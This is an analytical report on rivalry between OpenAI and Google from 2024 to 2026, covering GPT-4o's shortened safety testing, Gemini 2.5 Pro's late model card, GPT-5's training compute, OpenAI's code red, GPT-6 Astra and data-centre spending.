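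Even if OpenAI rushed GPT-4o because of Google, the rush may not have caused these deaths. The one-week tests covered catastrophic risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, not conversations with suicidal users. OpenAI also changed GPT-4o repeatedly after its launch. Carrier's own lawyers write that ChatGPT responded appropriately to her daughter throughout 2024, until later updates altered its behaviour. A longer test in May 2024 could not have examined the 2025 updates. But it might have led OpenAI to take emotional dependence more seriously, since early testers had already noticed users talking as if they had formed a bond with the model. OpenAI treated this in the system card as a subject for further study.

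OpenAI probably chose 13 May with Google in mind. Google had announced the date of its conference well in advance, and a company would normally avoid launching on the eve of a rival's biggest event unless it hoped to draw attention away from it. The date does not show how far OpenAI brought the launch forward, which could have been by months, as the lawsuits claim, or by a few days. OpenAI probably wasn't holding back a finished model, because the testers were still waiting for the final version shortly before the launch.

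### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had promised three times to publish the kind of information it left out in March 2025. At the White House in July 2023, it agreed to report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial tests. In October 2023, it accepted a G7 code of conduct with a similar duty to report abilities and limitations. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it promised to be open about its risk assessments and to explain what part outsiders, including governments, played in them.

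All these promises were voluntary. They also left some room for argument, since a company could dispute whether a model was more powerful than the state of the art. Google could hardly do so with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it advertised as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) found that Google had still not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9 April, about two weeks after its release. A spokesperson had told Nolan and Kahn on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming" and that Google had tested the model before release. The tests included development evaluations, which guide the work on a model, and assurance evaluations, which check it before release. Google did not answer when asked whether it had given the model to the British or American government's AI safety institute for testing. It had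 let the British institute test earlier Gemini models.

Google's other explanation was that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch in early April that such releases let Google collect feedback and improve a model before its full launch, when it would publish a card. This has some merit, because a report on an unfinished model can soon be out of date. But within days Google had opened the experimental version to ordinary users of its Gemini app, which made it "public" in any normal sense. The promise would cover very little if a company could avoid reporting by calling a model experimental.

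Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, about three weeks after releasing the model. The card was only a few pages long, and critics complained that it gave little detail on the safety tests and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on dangerous model abilities. Without the test results, readers could not judge how well Google had tested the model.

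When a safety report comes out late, people outside the company can't check the tests while the release is still in question, and businesses may build products on the model before they know its weaknesses. A duty to publish on the day of release also gives safety staff a reason to insist that their work be complete. A late report does not in itself make a model more dangerous, and Google may have finished all its tests in time.

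Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Nolan and Kahn that companies unable to keep even these basic promises were "releasing models too quickly in their competitive rush". Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute also saw more pressure to be first. Both were outside observers, and neither cited anyone involved in Google's decision. Another possible explanation is political. The new American administration had revoked its predecessor's executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance had argued in Paris that policies for growth should come before safety. Google therefore had less reason to fear the consequences of breaking a promise. It may also not have assigned enough people to write the card.

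### How the two cases compare

OpenAI shortened the final testing of GPT-4o and took much longer than Google did to publish a full report after launch. There is no evidence that Google shortened its testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | One week for the final catastrophic-risk tests, after about ten weeks of red teaming | Completed, according to Google; length not disclosed |
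| Tests by outside groups | Red teamers before launch; METR and Apollo Research only after the text release | Google did not say whether government institutes had tested it |
| Full report or model card | After 87 days | After about three weeks |
| Evidence of haste | Anonymous insiders, partly confirmed by an OpenAI representative | The missing card |
| Evidence that a rival was the reason | The date, press comment and unsourced claims in lawsuits | Opinions of outside critics |

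Critics attacked Google sharply, even though its delay was about a quarter as long as OpenAI's. One reason may be that OpenAI had announced its overall risk rating on the day of the launch. OpenAI did the same thing on a smaller scale in early 2025, when it released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before the system card. Nolan and Kahn treat both companies' delays as part of a general decline, and add that critics found Meta's report on its Llama 4 model too thin.

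The evidence that rivalry played a role is better for GPT-4o than for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it is strongest on the least important point, the choice of launch day. There is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders wanted to launch in May and that the testers had too little time. It is unknown whether the testers would have had more time without Google's conference. OpenAI's leaders could have set an equally tight date for the sake of customers or investors, and the representative's account suggests that part of the trouble was that the team was using the new policy on a major launch for the first time.

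The best argument that rivalry led Google to release Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card is that a delay could have shortened the model's lead. A model that leads the benchmarks in March may not lead them in May, so spending three weeks on a model card first could use up much of that time. This gives Google a motive but doesn't show that Google acted on it. Google could also have avoided choosing between an early release and a timely card by writing most of the card while it was still testing the model.

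## GPT-5, Gemini 3 and OpenAI's code red, 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, less than six months after GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT model had used more training compute than the one before it, but GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. One explanation is that competition left OpenAI no time for a larger training run, in which case rivalry made a frontier model smaller. Google released Gemini 3 that November, and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, responded by declaring a code red. GPT-5.2 followed so quickly that some reporters took it for OpenAI's answer to Google.

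| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 12 November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 |
| 1 December 2025 | Altman declares a code red |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |

### How a better model can need a smaller run

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, so any comparison is an outside estimate. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI wrote that GPT-4.5 very likely used more, but that the exact numbers were uncertain.

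Until about September 2024, developers usually used around a hundred times as much computation to pre-train a language model as to post-train it. Then researchers found better ways to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. With these methods, tripling post-training computation improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training computation, and was far cheaper. If a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, tripling the pre-training costs another $400 million, compared with $4 million for tripling the post-training.

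Epoch AI used the same figures to show how OpenAI could have got similar overall performance from a much smaller run:

| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With older post-training | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| With reasoning methods | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

With the new methods, the same $2 million achieves so much more that the developer can skip nine tenths of the pre-training, and the final run costs about a ninth as much. These round numbers are illustrative. Epoch AI suggests in a note that GPT-4.5 actually cost only slightly less than xAI's Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. The tenfold saving is also a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the test used to measure performance.

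OpenAI could have spent this saving on making GPT-5 better instead of doing a smaller run. It could have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5, or kept post-training the smaller model until its total cost matched GPT-4.5's. In the example, the second option would take $182 million of post-training, 91 times as much as before.

Epoch AI thinks that neither option was practical by the summer of 2025. Post-training at that scale needs a large supply of good problems, which take time to design and collect. Researchers also have to run many experiments first to find out what works, and a bigger model makes each experiment slower and more expensive.

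OpenAI could still have waited, but Epoch AI believes that strong market pressure led it not to. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, which threatened OpenAI's revenue. Many people had also expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023, and GPT-4.5 was probably a first attempt to build one.

OpenAI's total development compute probably grew even though the final training run for GPT-5 shrank, if estimates of the company's spending are roughly right. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Both figures come from projections reported by The Information, and the one for 2024 depends on a guess about how OpenAI spread the cost of its chips over several years.

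### Other reasons for a smaller model

Epoch AI cites no OpenAI document or employee for its claim about market pressure. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reaches the same conclusion, but its author relied heavily on Epoch AI's article and had copy-edited it, so this is hardly independent support.

The Transformer article gives more weight to a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. To keep up its earlier pattern of growth, OpenAI would have had to give GPT-5 about 100 times the compute of GPT-4, which it reportedly trained on 25,000 GPUs for 90 to 100 days. The usual chips of 2025 were about three times as fast as those, so a run of the same length would have needed

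25,000 × 100 / 3 ≈ 830,000 GPUs

OpenAI would not have had that many chips even if it had shut down ChatGPT and stopped all its experiments. A GPT-5 that followed the old pattern was therefore impossible by 2025, with or without competitors. But the shortage does not explain why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had already had enough chips to train GPT-4.5.

Serving costs are another possible reason, since a smaller model gives cheaper answers. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a developer with a tenth of the compute should divide both the parameters and the training data by about 3.2, the square root of ten, which would cut the cost of producing each token to about a third. OpenAI had good reason to want this saving because ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, and most of them paid nothing. Reasoning models offset part of the saving by writing longer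 answers.

Epoch AI says it isn't clear how much serving costs mattered. OpenAI could have kept them low without giving up the large training run by distilling a large model, which means training a small one to imitate it. It already had GPT-4.5 to start from. If it did distill GPT-4.5, or used it to generate training data for GPT-5, the two models are harder to compare, because one could reasonably count part of GPT-4.5's compute towards GPT-5 as well.

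A larger run may also have looked like a bad investment. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people, and You believes that OpenAI itself found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) mentions rumours, without naming a source, that many of OpenAI's large pre-training runs in 2025 produced models no better than earlier ones. If the rumours are true, OpenAI did try larger runs that year but got no better models from them, and competition would explain much less about GPT-5's size.

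The low price of the new post-training would have attracted OpenAI even without competitors. Competition better explains why OpenAI released GPT-5 in August instead of spending another six months or a year on it. A company under less pressure might have used that time for a bigger run. Epoch AI names only Anthropic as a competitor here, so there is little reason to think that Google in particular affected GPT-5's size.

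### What made Gemini 3 a threat

Google became OpenAI's main worry a few months later. It released Gemini 3 on 18 November and put it into its search engine and many other products the same day. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, contrasts this confident launch with the period after ChatGPT appeared, when Google had a chatbot but did not think it good enough to release.

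Google said that Gemini 3 had improved through both pre-training and post-training. This surprised people in the industry who thought that developers had largely exhausted the gains from pre-training, a view that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 had seemed to support. According to *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025), some suspected that it had surprised OpenAI too. A company can also improve pre-training with better data or a better design, so Google's statement is not evidence of a larger training run.

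The table compares Gemini 3 Pro with OpenAI's models. The Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is a weighted average of ten tests, and AIME is a mathematics competition. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3* gives the scores for both. Kahn reports the scores for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. These scores show how often each model matched or beat a human expert.

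| Test | Earlier OpenAI model | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 70 (GPT-5.1) | 73 | 73 |
| AIME 2025 | 96% (GPT-5.1 Codex) | 96% | 99% |
| GDPval | 38.8% (GPT-5) | 53.3% | 70.9% |

On the two tests that OpenAI did not design, Gemini 3 Pro beat OpenAI's best existing model by three points on one and tied it on the other. The lead was small, but OpenAI relied on having the best model to attract customers. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that losing the performance lead to Google could destroy OpenAI's business of selling other companies access to its models. Google could also afford to give Gemini away, which would threaten ChatGPT's subscriptions.

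Google's Gemini app also grew, from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million in October, before Gemini 3 came out. Nano Banana, a popular image generator that Google released in August, probably contributed to that growth. ChatGPT was still well ahead, with 800 million weekly users, a stricter measure than monthly users. But visits to its website fell from over 6 billion in October to 5.84 billion in November, while visits to Gemini's rose by 14 percent to 1.35 billion. These visit counts are preliminary traffic estimates from Similarweb and exclude use of the phone apps.

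### The code red memo

In late November Altman warned OpenAI's staff to expect "rough vibes" and temporary economic headwinds because of Google's revival. On 1 December he declared the code red in a memo. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, according to The Information, which first reported it.

OpenAI delayed work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse, Associated Press (2025) reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. It asked some of the employees working on advertising, agents and shopping to concentrate on ChatGPT. Altman encouraged temporary transfers between teams and planned a daily call for the people in charge of the improvements, according to NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push, Reveals Internal Memo*. He wanted better personalisation, image generation and model behaviour. It is not known how many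 people moved.

Most of these details come from anonymous sources or from journalists who had seen the memo. But Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, later confirmed the main point, telling reporters that a code red was a signal "to marshal resources in one particular area" and that the company had put more resources into ChatGPT.

The delays suggest that Altman took the threat seriously, since OpenAI needed money and was unlikely to postpone new income just to make a point. It was spending far more than it earned and was counting on raising another $100 billion. Kahn and colleagues note that it also needed income from advertising and shopping to reach its goal of breaking even by 2030.

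OpenAI had, however, declared code reds before, over the Chinese developer DeepSeek and over Anthropic's Claude. This one was to last eight weeks, longer than usual because of the holidays, and end in late January with another large product update. OpenAI also had a problem that Google had not caused, as one employee who worked on ChatGPT told Kahn and colleagues that the company had been getting distracted by its other projects. The release of Gemini 3 may have been a good moment for Altman to cut back work he already thought excessive.

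With the memo, OpenAI moved people and some computing power from products that might earn money later to the one that most customers already used. Google's code red three years earlier had affected safety staff and the speed of product reviews, but the reports on OpenAI's memo mention no similar change and no larger training run.

### Did Google bring GPT-5.2 forward?

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 and ten days after the code red memo. It came only 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come 97 days after GPT-5.

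The Verge had reported the previous week, citing unnamed sources, that GPT-5.2 was ready and would be OpenAI's first response to Gemini 3. Hall summarised the report in *Next ChatGPT upgrade imminent following 'code red' declaration* and wrote that the code red would bring the upgrade sooner than expected. The planned date The Verge gave, 9 December, was only two days off, so its sources probably knew OpenAI's plans.

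OpenAI's executives said GPT-5.2 should not be seen as a response to Gemini 3, because OpenAI develops several models at once and had been working on this one for many months, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Simo denied that the release was rushed, saying the code red had helped with it, "but that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular".

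She was almost certainly right that OpenAI had not built GPT-5.2 in response to Google. The model's training data ends on 31 August 2025, 79 days before Gemini 3 came out. A company can't prepare the data, pre-train a large model, post-train it and test it in the 23 days between the two releases. OpenAI also said that selected customers, including Notion and Shopify, had been trying GPT-5.2 for several weeks. If that means three weeks, they started around 20 November, two days after Gemini 3 came out and well before the code red.

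Simo could also be right that the code red did not set the date. In the code red memo, Altman promised a new reasoning model the following week and said it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI must therefore have already chosen the week when he declared the code red. It could still have chosen that week because of Gemini 3, which had been out for almost two weeks, and in that case The Verge's sources would also be right about the effect of competition.

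The broader denial, that GPT-5.2 was not a response to Gemini 3 at all, is harder to accept. A company with several models in progress can respond to a competitor without building a new one, by choosing which model to release first, stopping work on a feature that isn't ready, or setting aside more chips for the launch. OpenAI also had a reason to deny haste, since it was facing lawsuits accusing it of rushing GPT-4o. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI has not published the schedule that would settle the matter.

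It is also unclear how far OpenAI moved the release date. Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet that drew on The Information and The Wall Street Journal, wrote in December that OpenAI expected to release a model code-named Garlic in early 2026, possibly as GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. Garlic turned out to be GPT-5.2, according to Kahn and colleagues. If early 2026 was the plan, OpenAI brought the release forward by at least three weeks. But Altman had promised a new model for the following week in a memo sent around the same time, so the reporters may have been working from an outdated plan or confusing two models. The date could have moved by only a few days.

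No one has reported that OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's safety tests. Simo said the model was safer than its predecessors in nearly every respect, including its responses to users at risk of self-harm, but she was relying on OpenAI's own measurements.

### The return to larger runs

When GPT-5.2 came out, Aidan Clark, who led OpenAI's research on training, said the company had improved its methods across the board, including in pre-training, but he declined to give details. His statement suggests OpenAI had not given up on pre-training after GPT-4.5, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 needed a larger run.

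Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It expected the cheap gains from post-training to run out quickly, because developers could increase post-training compute about tenfold every four months. At that rate, $2 million of post-training would grow to $200 million in eight months, matching the cost of pre-training in the example, and tripling it would no longer be cheap. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. Epoch AI warned that a shortage of good training data or of suitable problems for reinforcement learning could still hold back a larger run.

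The model arrived in September 2026 under the name GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI described it as the product of its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data centre in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). "Largest" could refer to the number of chips, and OpenAI did not publish the training compute. A rough calculation is still possible, because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, named the type of chip. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI used Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems. Each of their GPUs can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision often used for training. If the run achieved 40 percent of that, its speed was

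100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 10^20 operations a second

GPT-4.5's compute is also uncertain. OpenAI's models had grown about a hundredfold with each whole version number, which suggests that GPT-4.5, half a version after GPT-4, used ten times its compute, or 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Astra's run would have passed that in 24 days, or in seven weeks if GPT-4.5 used twice as much. Large runs normally last for months, so Epoch AI's prediction very probably came true.

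It is less certain that OpenAI returned to larger pre-training in particular. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman would not discuss the model's internal details when asked whether Astra was based on a new pre-training run, though he said that much of the compute went into safety and alignment. But OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union, states that Astra is not a modification of any earlier model, which points to a new pre-training run. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists pre-training among the company's large investments in the model, along with reinforcement learning and alignment.

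In the Transformer article, You did not expect a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. At the speed calculated above, Astra's run would have reached that total in just under four months. But that total would include reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how long the run lasted.

The larger run fits Epoch AI's view that GPT-5 was a temporary exception, but it does not show that market pressure had made GPT-5 small. OpenAI would also have returned to larger runs if its main problem had been a shortage of chips. Gemini 3 did not cause OpenAI to build the computing capacity for Astra, because Epoch AI was already counting on the Texas site in September 2025, two months before Google released Gemini 3. At most, Google's success with pre-training could have encouraged OpenAI to use more of that capacity for one large run.

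## Spending on chips and data centres

OpenAI was able to train GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas because construction there had started about two years earlier, when nobody knew what Google would release in 2026. A company has to order buildings, power and chips long before it can use them. If it orders too little, it may have to turn customers away and train smaller models than its rivals, but ordering too much means it has to keep paying for machines that lose most of their value within a few years.

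### From a building site in Abilene to GPT-6 Astra

The Texas site is in Abilene. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, built it for the software and cloud company Oracle, which rents the computing power to OpenAI.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Crusoe starts building |
| January 2025 | OpenAI announces Stargate, its building programme with Oracle and the investor SoftBank, with Abilene as the first site |
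| June 2025 | Oracle starts delivering racks of Nvidia chips |
| September 2025 | OpenAI says it is already training models there |
| September 2026 | OpenAI releases Astra |
| Late 2026 | Oracle says construction is nearly complete |

The first computers were working about 15 months after construction began, but the whole campus, which will draw about 1.2 gigawatts, has taken more than two years. That fits Epoch AI's estimate of one to three years for sites of this size. When OpenAI committed to the site, it could at most have been betting that some rival would have a strong model by the time the site opened.

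The power supply limits how many chips the site can hold. Including cooling and the rest of the machine, a GPU of the kind OpenAI used for Astra needs very roughly 2 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them draw about 200 megawatts and the finished Abilene campus could run around 600,000. If a competitor had trained a model on a million such chips in 2026, OpenAI would have had to rent capacity beyond Abilene or link several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra, to match it.

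Companies are now setting these limits for the end of the decade. OpenAI's next large campus, at Shackelford in Texas, has all its permits and is about to receive its first chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Oracle Secures Funding for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract Targets*. Meta has agreed to lease data centres in Texas from 2028 and in Louisiana from 2029. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, show $1.08 trillion of commitments that extend past 2031.

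### How much the companies are spending

Capital expenditure is spending on lasting assets, here mainly chips, buildings and power. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on it in 2025. After their first-quarter results, they planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Financial Times figures published by Tom's Hardware. The table shows how their plans changed during the year, using figures from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Microsoft's third-quarter figure is from another Financial Times report, cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

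| Company | Plan for 2026, in January | In July | In October | Spent in July to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $130–145 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $175 billion | $170 billion | $45.2 billion |
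| Total | over $640 billion | $720–745 billion | $720–740 billion | $210 billion |

Not all of this spending is for AI. About a third of Amazon's third-quarter spending went to businesses other than cloud. The plans also depend on deliveries. Microsoft lowered its figure because other companies were late in handing over capacity. Alphabet would have to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its target, well above its record third quarter.

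All four expect to spend more in 2027. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, said the company's spending would "increase significantly" (TheWrap, *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*). Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion that year (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*). With spending already close to $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI argues that building could not accelerate much further without dramatic changes in the economy.

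OpenAI rents most of its computing power, so its commitments also appear in its suppliers' capital expenditure, and adding the two would count the same chips twice. Figures for its planned spending have varied widely. In November 2025, Altman spoke of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, OpenAI was telling investors it would be about $600 billion through 2030. In July, Hess (2026) reported an increase to $750 billion in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*, but Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cited a presentation from the same month that put the total at $856 billion.

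Contracts are a better guide to spending than plans. The German investor article *730 Milliarden versprochen, 50 Milliarden Umsatz* (2026) lists OpenAI's commitments as of December 2026 and compares them with each supplier's backlog, the orders it has signed but not yet delivered.

| Supplier | OpenAI's commitment | Largest possible share of the supplier's backlog |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | 45% |
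| Microsoft | $250 billion | 37% |
| Amazon | $138 billion | 24% |
| CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips | $22 billion | 17% |
| Cerebras, a chipmaker | $20 billion | Not given |

These contracts add up to $730 billion, but many of the amounts are upper limits, and the contracts run for five to eight years. Oracle's main contract doesn't start until 2027. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, calculated that the disclosed contracts would cost OpenAI $614 billion by 2030 if every site opened on time, and less if some were late or cancelled, according to IT之家's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. If the July presentation covers the same kinds of spending, OpenAI had yet to sign contracts for about $240 billion of its plan, the part it could most easily postpone or drop.

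### How Google and OpenAI pay

Until early 2026, Google could pay for its data centres with the cash its business generated. In the third quarter, its parent company, Alphabet, generated $42.3 billion in cash from operations and spent $51.4 billion on capital expenditure, its second consecutive quarterly shortfall. A $5.2 billion payment for a European fine accounted for more than half of the $9.1 billion gap. Alphabet also raised $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. It still held $265 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover more than a year of capital expenditure at the planned rate.

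OpenAI has no comparable reserve. It ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about a fifth below its internal target for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. Its commitments are more than 14 times that revenue. Moerdler expects the contracts' yearly cost to reach $184 billion in 2031, so OpenAI's revenue would have to nearly quadruple just to pay for its computing power.

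For now, OpenAI depends on money from other companies, some of which are also its suppliers. Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest $100 billion but took a $30 billion stake instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Much of what Nvidia invests comes back to it when OpenAI or a cloud company buys Nvidia's chips. Oracle has about $167 billion of debt and a credit rating one step above junk. It says it has raised all the money it needs to fulfil its contract with OpenAI.

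This makes OpenAI more exposed to a rival's success than Google, which can draw on its reserves and advertising income when it has a bad quarter. The Journal's sources blamed much of OpenAI's stalled revenue on the slow start of its newest model, GPT-6.2. By then OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion, down from at least $30 billion at a higher valuation. A disappointing model could therefore leave OpenAI with fewer chips two years later, although shares in AI companies were falling generally that autumn and investors might have offered less anyway.

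Google designs its own TPUs, so it avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin on them. It still needs outside factories to make the chips and, like its competitors, it needs memory and electricity. Pichai told investors in early 2026 that Google had been "supply constrained", according to CRN's *Google CEO On Being ‘Supply Constrained’*.

### Why Google sells computing power to its rivals

Despite this shortage, Google supplies companies that compete with Gemini. Reuters reported in June 2025 that OpenAI would rent computing power from Google's cloud business, and Anthropic announced that October that it would use up to a million TPUs. Google now also sells complete TPU systems, which include the chips, networking and software. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to the growth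 of Google's cloud business.

Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and $11.1 billion of this, or 36 percent, was operating income. Larger orders spread the cost of designing each new TPU over more chips and probably give Google more influence with manufacturers. If Gemini lost customers to Claude, Google would still earn money from the chips that ran Claude and from its stake in Anthropic. Refusing to sell to Anthropic might not slow it much, since it could buy from Amazon or Nvidia. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's computing deals at $517 billion, citing The Information.

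Google allocates its chips first to developing AGI, followed by Search, YouTube and Cloud, according to a summary of its July 2026 investor call in Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Google rents extra capacity from other companies to serve its large customers. It seems to want to sell to competitors without giving up the chips its own researchers need most.

Google lets rivals use its chips, which makes more sense if it is competing with Microsoft and Amazon for cloud customers as well as with OpenAI and Anthropic over models. Its capital expenditure is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is racing OpenAI. Some of the $200 billion pays for capacity that other companies use to train models, and when OpenAI or Anthropic orders more capacity to keep up with the other, a cloud company such as Google may have to build it.

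### Where the computing power goes

The best figures on how a developer divides its computing power are for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based them on documents OpenAI had shown to investors.

| Use | Cost in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, other research and unreleased models | $4.5 billion | 66% |

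The documents date from September 2024, so the last quarter's figures are projections. The documents probably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. But experiments cost about nine times as much as final runs, a gap too large for these uncertainties to reverse.

One model accounted for most of the final-run spending. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of each range, taken as a geometric mean, gives

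63,000 × 122 × 24 × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

The same calculation for Astra shows how little of a company's yearly budget even a record run may need. Suppose that OpenAI used 100,000 GPUs for four months at $3 an hour:

100,000 × 120 × 24 × $3 ≈ $860 million

That is less than 2 percent of the roughly $50 billion that Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to computing in 2026. The length and price are assumptions, but even a run costing three times as much would take only about 5 percent. The number of chips a company can connect and keep free at the same time limits final runs more than the yearly budget does. A large new site such as Abilene therefore helps much more than the same number of chips spread across ordinary cloud contracts.

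Serving users takes more each year. By October 2026 outside developers were using Google's models to process nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, or about 530 million a second. If the average model had 100 billion active parameters, a figure Google does not publish, then at two operations per parameter this work would need

530 million × 2 × 100 billion ≈ 10^20 operations a second

That speed is about the same as the estimate for Astra's training run, and Google would have to sustain it all year. The figure excludes Google's search engine and the Gemini app, which has a billion users. But smaller models may have processed many of the tokens, so the true figure could be several times lower.

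A developer with twice as many chips can serve more users or test more ideas without training a larger model. OpenAI did this in 2025, when its total spending on research computing rose even though the final training run for GPT-5 was smaller. Competition may still have driven the extra experiments, because the company that tries more ideas is likely to find a good one sooner. In that case, higher capital spending would speed up model improvement more than it increased model size.

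### Fear of rivals or demand from customers?

Executives have said they worry more about building too little than too much. In July 2024 Pichai told investors that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse.

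Zuckerberg was plainly talking about a race. It is less clear that Pichai was, because he added that Google could use spare capacity elsewhere in its business and that the infrastructure would last a long time. Even a company with no close rival might prefer owning some idle data centres for a while to losing years of sales. Both men were also defending their spending to sceptics.

Figures since then show that customers want the capacity. Google Cloud already had a backlog of $240 billion at the end of 2025. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported that Google Cloud's revenue had grown 82 percent in a year, and Alphabet raised its spending plan the same month. In October he said developers had used the new Gemini 4 Argon far more heavily than Gemini 3 even though capacity was limited, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Amazon's chief executive,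 Andy Jassy, expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40 percent in each of the next two years, and called this a "once in a lifetime opportunity" when an analyst asked about the cost.

However, some of these customers are AI developers that are themselves buying because of competition. OpenAI alone may account for 45 percent of Oracle's backlog and 37 percent of Microsoft's. A cloud company may therefore be building to meet real demand, even when much of that demand comes from two or three laboratories trying to outdo one another. An insurer that rents computing power for its call centre, by contrast, would probably want the service whoever had the best model. The cloud companies don't publish how much of their backlog comes from each kind of customer, and without those figures one can't separate demand driven by competition between laboratories from other demand.

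Shortages of chips and grid connections add a motive for spending that has little to do with present demand. A company that orders early leaves less for the others, so each has a reason to order sooner and more than it otherwise would. Hess, a journalist, describes OpenAI's reported plan to increase its spending to $750 billion as an attempt to gain an edge while companies were competing intensely for computing power. No internal document supports this account, but OpenAI would have had good reason to act this way. It could have been thinking mainly of Anthropic, whose own deals came to more than two thirds as much.

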